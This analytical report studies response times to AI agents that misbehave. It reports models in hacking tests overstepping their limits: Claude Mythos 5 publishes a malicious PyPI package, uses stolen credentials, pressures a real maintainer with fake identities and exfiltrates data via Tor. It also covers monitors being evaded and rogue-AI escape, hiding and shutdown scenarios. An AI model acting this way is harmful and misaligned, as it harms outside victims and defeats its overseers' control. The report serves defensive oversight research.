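In one of the three incidents found in July, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later, after 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them. One of these systems leaked login credentials, and Claude used them to get into that company's database.

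PyPI did not need to know who had uploaded the malicious package, or whether a person or an AI had written it. It had already decided what its systems should do with such packages. Attribution and decision therefore took no time, and detection and execution took the whole hour. Anthropic had the complete record of what its model was doing but did not learn about the package until July.

The removal took away only one of Claude's means of acting. It did not revoke the stolen credentials or end the run, and Claude was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. PyPI completed its response within about an hour, but Anthropic had not yet begun to respond.

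There was plenty of time to intervene before Claude published the package. Claude had settled on the plan by about the 69th of its 1,881 actions and published the package at around the 1,395th, after spending most of the intervening time trying to get an account. If the actions were evenly spaced, at least seven hours passed between the plan and publication, even if this was the shortest of the runs.

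Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents. Another new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI run because it treated Claude's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated as true. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack also depends on reading reasoning, so this failure is a reason to treat that claim with some caution.

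### AISI's three days and one hour

AISI was testing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. To measure the most the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

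The worst run lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent mistook a public software project for part of the exercise, tried to add malicious code to it, and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code.

The unsanctioned activity began on Saturday 25 July. On Tuesday morning, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious code. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI ordered the shutdown before it knew how many runs had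 gone wrong, and staff reviewed all 122 afterwards.

People outside AISI had already dealt with the worst attempt. A member of the public suspected that code from the agent was malicious, opened it in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer, who rejected the agent's change. The agent kept up the pressure until its allotted time ran out, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The maintainer could protect the project without knowing that an AI was involved, but he could not stop the agent. Because it used fake identities, he had no obvious way to find out who could stop it.

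The agent was also unlikely to stop by itself. Mythos 5 abandoned an attack already under way in only 2% of Anthropic's replays of the run, Infobae reports. Adding explicit evidence that the developers were real raised that to 5%. Inserting a warning before the attack cut the share of replays in which the model attacked from 83% to 13%.

### Why AISI did not notice sooner

The agent's use of Tor triggered AISI's alert. If the agent had used an ordinary connection throughout, the general monitoring might have missed it, since AISI expected these agents to use the internet. AISI acknowledges that dedicated real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

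That seems right, because misbehaviour was much more common in this test than in Anthropic's. A random sample of ten of the 43 Mythos 5 transcripts would have had a 93% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action. However, some of those actions came late in long runs, so someone reading on the first day might have found fewer.

Recognising the problem automatically is harder. In a hacking test, permitted and forbidden actions both look like hacking, and AISI concedes that this complicates its plan to have a second model review each action before it happens. A list of permitted websites would avoid much of the difficulty, because it blocks real targets without judging what the agent is trying to do. The Hacker News reports that work on such a list had been waiting since April while AISI prioritised building harder tests. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, calls the attacks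 on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and the safeguards being off. AISI has since stopped giving its hacking tests open internet access by default.

### The share of each stage

For Anthropic, the calculation below starts on 30 April, the last day of the month in which the earliest incidents in its first review occurred, and detection ends on 23 July. For AISI, it starts at the end of 25 July and assumes the alert came at 9 a.m. Apart from the assumed alert time, these choices make detection as short as the dates allow.

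| Stage | Anthropic | Share | AISI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 84 days | 98.8% | 57 hours | 98.3% |
| Attribution | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Decision and execution | 1 day at most | 1.2% | 1 hour at most | 1.7% |
| Total | 85 days | | 58 hours | |

Detection takes up almost all of both lags, although one is about 35 times as long as the other. If AISI had ended the runs twice as fast, it would have saved at most half an hour, whereas an alert on the evening of 26 July would have saved a day and a half.

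Attribution took no time because both organisations found the problem in records of their own agents. The same transcript showed what had happened, which model had done it and who had started the run. The maintainer and Anthropic's victims did not have these records.

Execution was easy for a similar reason. Anthropic and AISI had started the runs themselves, so they could end them without a court order, a foreign registry's consent or a customer's permission. A mistaken stop would also have done little harm, because it would have delayed the two organisations somewhat and nobody outside them depended on the tests.

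OpenAI had the same control over its runs in June, yet it let its test continue for eight days after an alert, so that control can't explain why Anthropic and AISI decided so quickly. One likely reason is that AISI's team found malicious code aimed at a real project, whereas OpenAI's responders had found agents probing OpenAI's own network during a hacking test. By late July, the news from Hugging Face had also made the danger much easier to believe. Anthropic stopped its tests when it found that Claude might have reached the internet, a day before it had identified the incidents.

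The one hour for execution at AISI doesn't include cleanup. An agent had left a login token and instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and agents in three other runs used the token. Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had left there, but AISI and GitHub had removed it by 4 August. If the cutoff counts as complete only after that removal, execution took up to a week and was the longest stage, though AISI had already ended all the runs that could have used the material.

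### One disclosure leads to another

Anthropic had held the evidence of the April intrusions for about three months before OpenAI's announcement gave it a reason to search. The search took about a day. In the SolarWinds case, investigators suspected the product but failed to find the malicious code, and FireEye later needed thousands of hours to find it. A warning from another organisation saves far more time when the recipient has kept complete records and knows what to look for in them.

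On 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified it, Irregular reported an incident to OpenAI, according to Noqta's *UK AI Security Institute* (2026). An OpenAI model had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, much as Claude had in four of the six runs. The Hacker News adds that Irregular has told OpenAI of related incidents involving other developers. Anthropic's notice probably prompted at least some of this reporting, though OpenAI's own announcement may have too. In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders.

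If OpenAI had published what its team saw in late May, and Anthropic had reacted within two days as it did in July, Anthropic would have stopped its tests before the June incident and might have spared the victim. But a report of agents leaving each other messages would probably not have led anyone to search 141,006 transcripts, whereas the July announcement named a real victim and described a serious attack.

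AISI's agents, which had open internet access, still started attacking real targets four days after that announcement. Anthropic could have given a more specific warning. By Friday, 24 July, the day before those attacks began, it knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems in a test without safeguards. Anthropic's account of whom it notified names Irregular and the three victims, but no other testers. If Anthropic had called AISI that Friday and AISI had cut off internet access before the weekend, the attacks on real people and projects could not have taken place.

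## Simulated crises: what officials do before they know who is attacking

In the real cases so far, responders never delayed a cutoff to find out who was responsible, but none of them had to consider going to war. Officials might find it much harder to act without knowing the culprit if an attack had killed people and might have come from a foreign state. The evidence on this comes from exercises in which people play the officials.

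### A lethal attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns, and the players did not have to prepare.

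In turn 1, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. Nobody could tell the players who was responsible. In turn 2, set a week later, a briefing confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread through systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories, and nobody knew their goals.

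Fifty people took part, with 11 to 14 in each run. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs, from one official among the 12 players in the third to all 11 players in the fourth.

### Why the response depended on the suspect

Players in every run tried to work out who was behind the attack and whether China was involved, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the attackers were terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

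The players thought they could not do all of this at once. It would be very difficult to mobilise forces against China while asking it to cooperate closely.

The difference comes from what each attacker would respond to. A state has leaders who want something and can call off an attack, so another government can threaten or bargain with them. The AI in the game did not communicate, and the players could only guess at its goals, so they did not know what threat or offer might work. They could still try to cut it off, but it was also running on machines in other countries. The US government would need the Chinese government's help to disconnect data centres across China, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to give it while American forces were preparing to fight them.

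A wrong guess would do damage either way. If the United States mobilised against China over something an AI had done, it would lose the partner it most needed and might start a war. If it asked China for help and China was the attacker, it could reveal which of its systems were compromised and how it planned to defend them. Waiting for certainty would avoid both mistakes but give a rogue AI more time to spread.

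Whether a human directed the AI therefore matters far more to a government in this position than to a company protecting its own network. Tracing the agents to a Chinese company, for example, would not answer that question. They might have escaped by accident, in which case the Chinese government would be a likely ally, or they might be acting on that government's orders. So the players wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, as well as a way to identify the agents' owner.

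### What could start at once

The players also looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. The table lists these and the main responses that depended on the culprit.

| Action | Before attribution? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications | Yes | Helps against any attacker |
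| Isolate data centres that may be compromised | Yes | Limits the damage whoever is behind it |
| Plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles | Yes | The machines are dangerous whoever controls them |
| Mobilise against China | No | Would ruin cooperation against terrorists or an AI |
| Lock down networks jointly with China | No | Could help the attacker if it is China |
| Rally other countries against the attacker | No | They need to know whom they are opposing |
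| Counterattack the AI | No | Makes sense only if an AI is responsible |

Isolating a data centre is already a partial cutoff, so even in this scenario some of the execution could begin on the first day. Attribution did not delay that step, but it delayed a joint lockdown with China by the whole week.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were vulnerable or how to coordinate with the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. When they tried to list the infrastructure to disconnect, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is much too general to identify specific systems. They also wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy. The players would still have lacked all of this information if someone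 had identified the attacker on the first day. CISA was better placed in December 2020 because FireEye had told it which program to disconnect.

Uncertainty could also make the players less cautious. They said that if they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards more aggressive responses and accept more disruption to prevent another.

Other exercises give some idea of how much these results depend on the scenario. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report covers seven sessions of its Societal Warfare games, held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploited Americans' grievances about AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Although no rogue AI was involved, the players also struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond.

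Officials can be slow to respond even when they know where the danger comes from. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the players knew which model it was and who had built it. They still spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had two problems that faster attribution would not have solved: their own government had funded the developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure, and they had to rely on that developer for information about the model's risks.

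### A worldwide shutdown that came too late

*AI 2027* is a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development and surpasses humans by the end of 2027. Its creators also run a game based on it. One session, held in Washington, included well-known AI experts and current or former officials. According to a participant, the AI went rogue so openly that nobody had to wonder who was responsible. The players took a few months to agree on an international shutdown and disconnect all the servers. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had lost.

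They had also switched off the other AIs, including any that might have helped them against the one that escaped. Most of the players concluded that it could outmanoeuvre everyone else and find a way to regain power.

On this account, the response failed at execution, but the participant does not say when the copies got out. If they escaped during the months of shutting down, a faster shutdown might have stopped them. If they had already escaped when the players gave the order, even an overnight shutdown would have failed, because the players had noticed too late. Either way, the players would have had to return to detection, this time searching for an AI that was hiding.

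| Stage | Robot Insurgency | *AI 2027* game |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Immediate, because people had died | The AI gave itself away |
| Attribution | A week | None needed |
| Decision | Depended on the suspect | Agreed on a worldwide shutdown |
| Execution | Not played | A few months, and incomplete |

The two games produced delays in different stages because of how they were designed. RAND's players only had to advise the president, so they never found out how long a shutdown would take. The players in Washington tried to carry one out, but the AI they faced had made attribution easy. A real crisis could include both delays. Officials might spend weeks establishing that an AI was responsible and then need months to remove it.

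### How much to trust the clock

The designers chose how fast time passed, so the week and the months are not measurements. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes another session of the *AI 2027* game, in which he played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. If that means three months, each minute of discussion took three days of game time. If the Washington session ran at a similar pace, "a few months" may mean a single round, and the game could not have shown whether a shutdown took two days or three months.

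RAND's designers also chose the one-week wait for attribution, which may be optimistic, since the US government took four months after the Orion order to formally name Russia. They decided that attribution would arrive and that it would be certain, whereas real officials may have to act on an assessment that their own agencies dispute.

Designers also decide how much the players know at the start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company and later added signs of foreign interference. Players who receive such a briefing will naturally ask who is responsible. RAND's scenario presented both military options against states and the shutdown of digital systems in the first turn, so it is unsurprising that players noticed the conflict between them.

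Players also face no real consequences. Someone who orders the world's servers disconnected in a game does not have to deal with hospitals that have lost their records or companies that cannot pay their staff. Real officials would probably take longer to give that order, so decision times in games are likely to be too short for drastic cutoffs. For smaller steps they could be too long, because real officials have staff, intelligence reports and more than two hours.

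The AI's side is no more realistic. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values, and he thinks a superintelligence would have made better plans than he did. The defeat in Washington was the players' own assessment of their position. It is evidence of what a group of well-informed people expected, but it does not show that an AI on a few computers would have won.

Exercises are better at exposing conflicts between plans and gaps in information. The conflict between confronting China and asking for its help does not depend on the game's clock, and the fourth group, made up entirely of officials, discussed the same choice as the analysts. The players' ignorance of what to switch off is believable because many of them had worked in the agencies that ought to know. Girven, whose RAND team has run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.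 Gruetzemacher notes that very little work deals with what to do once an AI is already operating outside human control, so there is little else to rely on.

Smith and colleagues suggest running the scenario again with players who can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. This could test how much attribution delays the decision. If those players still could not agree on a response, or could not say which systems to shut down, better attribution would save less time than the first four groups believed.

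### Who could give the order

RAND's players began with a committee already in session. In a real emergency, officials might first have to establish who was in charge, which would lengthen the decision stage. CNN found little consensus at the White House about who is ultimately responsible for overseeing AI, and an expert close to the discussions called the situation "somewhat of a mess".

Several parts of the government have some claim to a role in the response. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In October 2026, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began 120 days of work on AI policy. It is to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according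 to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a senior defence official will build the system through which AI companies warn the government of incidents. Geller (2026) notes in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, which gave the order in the SolarWinds case, has been absent from public discussions of the task force.

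The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA's director, order a company to shut down its AI after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The bill would settle who signs the order, but it sets no time limit for the consultation. In October it was still a proposal, with support in both parties and from some of the industry, according to an Axios article carried in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026).

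The bill would also require some attribution before the secretary could give an order. The secretary would have to determine that an AI covered by the law had caused or been involved in a qualifying incident, and the order would go to the company responsible for that AI. Unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people would qualify. The attack in RAND's scenario killed 26, but the secretary could not have used this power during the first week, because nobody knew that an AI was responsible or which company to send the order to.

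## Carrying out a cutoff: a company that complies and an AI that has spread

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its newest models, and within about five hours the company had switched them off for every customer worldwide. Officials feared that people would misuse the models rather than that an AI had gone rogue, but the case still shows how long one developer took to withdraw models from machines it controls. Nobody has yet had to remove an AI that has copied itself to computers around the world. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what a government could try in that situation and doubted that any of it would work reliably.

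### An evening to withdraw two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations.

On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time officials gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain. Anthropic left the models running.

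The binding order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., according to IsDown (2026), a site that collects such notices. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Execution therefore took between three and a half and a little over four and a half hours.

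The government had spent almost as long asking, with four hours and 21 minutes between the 1 p.m. call and the order. Access ended about seven and a half hours after the 90 minutes ran out. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It had not complied after the phone call, but it obeyed the legal order despite disagreeing with it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company faced financial and civil penalties if it refused the order.

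A company that wanted to resist might have had grounds to go to court. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export controls were designed for things that cross borders, whereas these models stay in the United States while people abroad use them over the internet. If Anthropic had fought the order before complying, the cutoff could have taken weeks instead of an evening.

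Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic also needed help from other companies to carry out the shutdown. Amazon, whose warning had started the affair, sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Anthropic asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). In Anthropic's own products, new sessions switched to other Claude models, open Fable 5 sessions ended in an error and developers' requests to the model failed, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*.

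### What stayed on, and how access returned

Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8. Some organisations also kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version used for security research, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

It is less clear what happened to the two suspended models inside the company. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the order limited access to US nationals, so American employees could lawfully have kept using them. Anthropic announced only that it was disabling the models for customers and did not mention its American staff. Some of those employees probably kept running Fable 5, since Anthropic spent the following two weeks investigating the flaw and testing a repair. The order's published terms did not require the company to delete the model's weights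 or stop its computers.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide, who had been without it for more than 18 days. Access through other companies' cloud services was to follow.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair as a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. In more than 99% of cases, it blocked the technique Amazon had reported, and government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong. On the day of the order, an official had given Axios a different condition, that the models must stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The government may have wanted both the repair and the stronger defences.

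### Why a willing operator is the easy case

A model hosted by a company runs only when it receives a request. Anthropic could close every route by which requests reached Fable 5, because it either ran the route itself or had a contract with the company that did. Customers' AI agents that relied on Fable 5 to choose their next action would have stopped too. Any ordinary programs those agents had already started on customers' machines could have kept running.

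The shutdown met no resistance. As far as anyone has reported, neither model had opened accounts that Anthropic didn't know about or put copies of itself on someone else's servers. The five hours measure how fast a cooperative company can withdraw a service, not how fast it could remove an AI that was trying to stay, or even find every running copy of its own model. In July, OpenAI took nine days to find every running copy of its model, on its own machines and with no resistance.

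### Each wider step needs more people

A powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. Companies are instead building cutoffs that vary in how much they stop. MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then block the credentials the agent needs.

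The table lists the main measures from narrowest to widest, with times from the cases in earlier sections where there are any.

| Measure | Who has to act | Time taken | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the AI's runs | The operator | Within an hour of the alert at AISI | Whatever the AI has left on other systems |
| Revoke credentials | Each organisation that issued them | Under six hours at OpenAI on 5 July | Credentials nobody knows the AI has |
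| Withdraw a model from customers | The developer and the cloud companies that resell it | Under five hours for Fable 5 | Copies the developer doesn't control |
| Suspend a cloud account | The cloud company | No public figure | The AI's other accounts |
| Isolate a data centre | Its owner, and perhaps a government | No public figure | Copies in other data centres |
| Block internet addresses worldwide | Registries in over a hundred countries | Four weeks for Conficker's version C | Direct links between machines |
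| Shut down most of the internet | Network companies and governments on every continent | Never tried | Copies that keep running offline |

An operator can end a run without outside help. Revoking credentials involves outsiders if the AI has stolen them from somebody else, which is why OpenAI had to ask Hugging Face for help on 20 July. A cloud company has to believe the person asking before it suspends an account, and the suspension may also cut off a paying customer's legitimate work. Isolating a data centre stops the work of everyone who rents space in it, so the owner will want strong evidence or a legal order.

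If a cutoff works only when every party has acted, the slowest party determines how long it takes. Suppose each party has a 95% chance of acting within a day, independently of the others. The chance that all n parties act within a day is 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three parties, 54% for twelve and less than 1% for a hundred. Real parties influence each other, and missing a small one may not matter much, but adding parties still makes a quick and complete cutoff less likely.

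Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure people have to give up. The lowest disrupts at most a single data centre, and a developer can often carry it out alone. The middle one includes shutting down whole cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. In the highest, governments switch off power and factories, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve that for an AI about to disempower humanity, and would first require very confident verification and approval from the highest political level, both of which would take time.

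He doesn't expect incidents to move up through these classes gradually. An AI that has outgrown one data centre has probably spread to many, so few emergencies would call for shutting down exactly two or three. If he is right, execution time would also jump from hours to something much longer. He describes a short period in which a capable AI has just got free but still depends on computers that people can identify. Responders who act in that period face a task closer to Anthropic's in June, but after it they are left with the kind of measures Vermeer examined.

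### Three last resorts

Vermeer chose measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and quickly. He left out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be a critical part of any response. He assumes the government has established that the AI is spreading and that a catastrophe is likely and imminent. His analysis therefore begins after detection, attribution and the assessment of the threat, and most of it is about execution. He gives very few durations, mainly because nobody has tried any of these measures on this scale.

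#### A nuclear pulse

The United States would explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground, where it would create high voltages in wires and circuits and might destroy the electronics the AI runs on. At the standard estimate of the peak, 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which can ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, leaving 50 volts, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are especially well shielded by the way they are built. Many devices also have some protection against surges. He sees no practical way to find out how much damage a pulse would do short of setting one off.

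One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometres, the United States would need about 150 explosions. It would also have to wait for the atmosphere to recover between them. Nobody knows how long that would take, so the total duration is unknown. Vermeer doesn't estimate how long it would take to prepare the warheads and their rockets.

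In principle, only the US government would have to agree, but other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack and might retaliate. Washington would have to convince them beforehand that it was not an attack, which means negotiating with rivals during an emergency.

The pulse would also wreck the power grids and communications that people need to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover before people did. If responders know which buildings to target, Vermeer thinks cutting the power would be better. That leaves the pulse for cases where they don't know, which require the most warheads.

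#### Shutting down the internet

The aim here is to stop the AI from spreading and to keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three approaches.

The first concerns routing, in which networks find paths for data by announcing to one another which addresses they can reach. If all the big companies at the core of the internet withdrew their announcements at once, almost everything would become unreachable. The US government would have to control nearly all of those companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. Nobody publishes a complete list of them. Automatic systems that watch for routing failures would probably start to undo the change, and a capable AI might set up other paths through smaller networks.

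The second is to disable the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 servers at its root. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. That is far fewer organisations to contact than the hundred-odd registries the Conficker Working Group had to deal with. But many other computers keep copies of the directory's entries, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. More seriously, an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without names. Blocking names worked against Conficker because it was programmed to look for them.

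The third approach is to physically disconnect the more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and the undersea cables, which number more than 600 including planned ones. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Going further would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement between countries. Even then, satellites and private cables would carry some data, and Vermeer judges that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet fast enough to be useful.

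Gruetzemacher thinks a partial shutdown could still help, although the AI would probably keep spreading. He reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so their views on this are not fully independent.

None of these approaches removes the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services and the control systems of power plants and factories would lose connections they rely on.

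#### Software that hunts the AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other software against the AI, in one of two forms. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Nobody has built either for this purpose, and Vermeer does not estimate how long it would take. He also does not discuss whose permission would be needed, though the software would have to enter computers all over the world without their owners' agreement. The people fighting the Conficker worm ran into that problem with a much simpler fix.

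The main difficulty is control. A hunter under close human control may lose to an opponent with no such limits, and a fully independent hunter could become a second rogue AI. The vermin could have a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A government would have one advantage, since it could give its hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the internet shutdown, but he calls them highly speculative.

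He suggests combining the three, with hunting software first, then internet shutdowns to limit the AI's spread, and the pulse only if everything else has failed. The first two could conflict, since software that spreads over the internet can't easily reach disconnected machines.

### When the work would be finished

Carrying out a cutoff takes hours or days while the AI runs only on machines its operator knows about, but it may have no definite end once copies are running in unknown places.

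A simple model gives the condition for finishing at all. Suppose responders search the world's computers in rounds. Each round finds a share q of the copies, and every copy that survives has become r copies by the time of the next round. The number of copies then changes from N to

N × (1 − q) × r

Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each round of searching finds 90% of them, and each survivor doubles before the next round. The second round then starts with 200 copies and the third with 40, and about five rounds are enough. If each survivor instead becomes ten copies between rounds, the number returns to 1,000 before each round, however long the search goes on. If the survivors copy themselves faster than that, the number grows.

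Of Vermeer's options, hunting software would raise q, while digital vermin and an internet shutdown would lower r. A shutdown might also lower q, because the searchers need the network too. A shorter gap between rounds would help by leaving the AI less time to copy itself. A large model's need for powerful hardware would also slow its copying and leave it fewer places to hide. But Vermeer was considering an AI that could survive without human maintainers, which would be far more capable than any in the 2026 incidents.

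Even if responders found every copy, they would have trouble confirming it. When a search finds nothing, there could be no copies left, or the remaining ones could be dormant. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI might leave inactive copies on ordinary devices. Responders can easily keep a cloud account suspended until they are sure, but the damage from an internet shutdown would grow every day, giving officials a strong reason to restore service on weaker evidence.

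One proposal would make it less important to find every copy. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that someone could stop a copy by letting the licence for its chips lapse, without knowing where they were. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but their makers would have to harden them against tampering. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to put the mechanism in every such chip, and any chips sold before that would keep working without a licence.

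## Deciding in advance when to stop an AI

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents in a hacking test were misbehaving but advised that the test did not have to stop. In August the company announced a rule that makes such advice harder to give. Such rules settle part of the decision before an incident, so responders have less to argue about after an alert.

### The thirty-minute rule

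OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the steps from detecting suspicious activity to pausing it. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of this system finding concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

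If everyone keeps to these limits, the order to pause comes within about an hour of the monitor's finding. But the monitor may not find anything until long after the AI's first unauthorised action. The rule therefore limits the decision stage to half an hour and sets no limit on most of the detection stage.

A thirty-minute limit does nothing about an action that sets off no alert, and some actions may never set one off. Axios reports that Anthropic tried its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks on every try and caught only eight every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the newer model GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try.

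OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

The rule still depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is working on a system that would end tests if paged staff don't respond within "a short period of time", which it has not specified. Its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It is also writing down who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Deciding who can approve a restart may matter as much as deciding who can stop a run, since the restart of 7 July undid a cutoff that had taken only hours.

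OpenAI's accounts of the rule give targets but do not report how many severe alerts there have been, how quickly staff answered them or how often they paused anything, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company meets its own limits. In early September, people still made the decision to stop an AI working inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes internal monitoring that pages staff who can stop the work, while the monitoring of customers' use of Astra can pause or end a conversation by itself.

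### Who has to prove what

After a severe alert at OpenAI, a test is supposed to stop unless somebody shows that it can continue. This reverses the usual default, and it changes the outcome only when responders are still unsure after half an hour, as they often will be with an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

Whether it makes sense to stop under uncertainty depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and K the cost of pausing for nothing. A pause is worthwhile if

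p × H > (1 − p) × K, which means p > K / (K + H)

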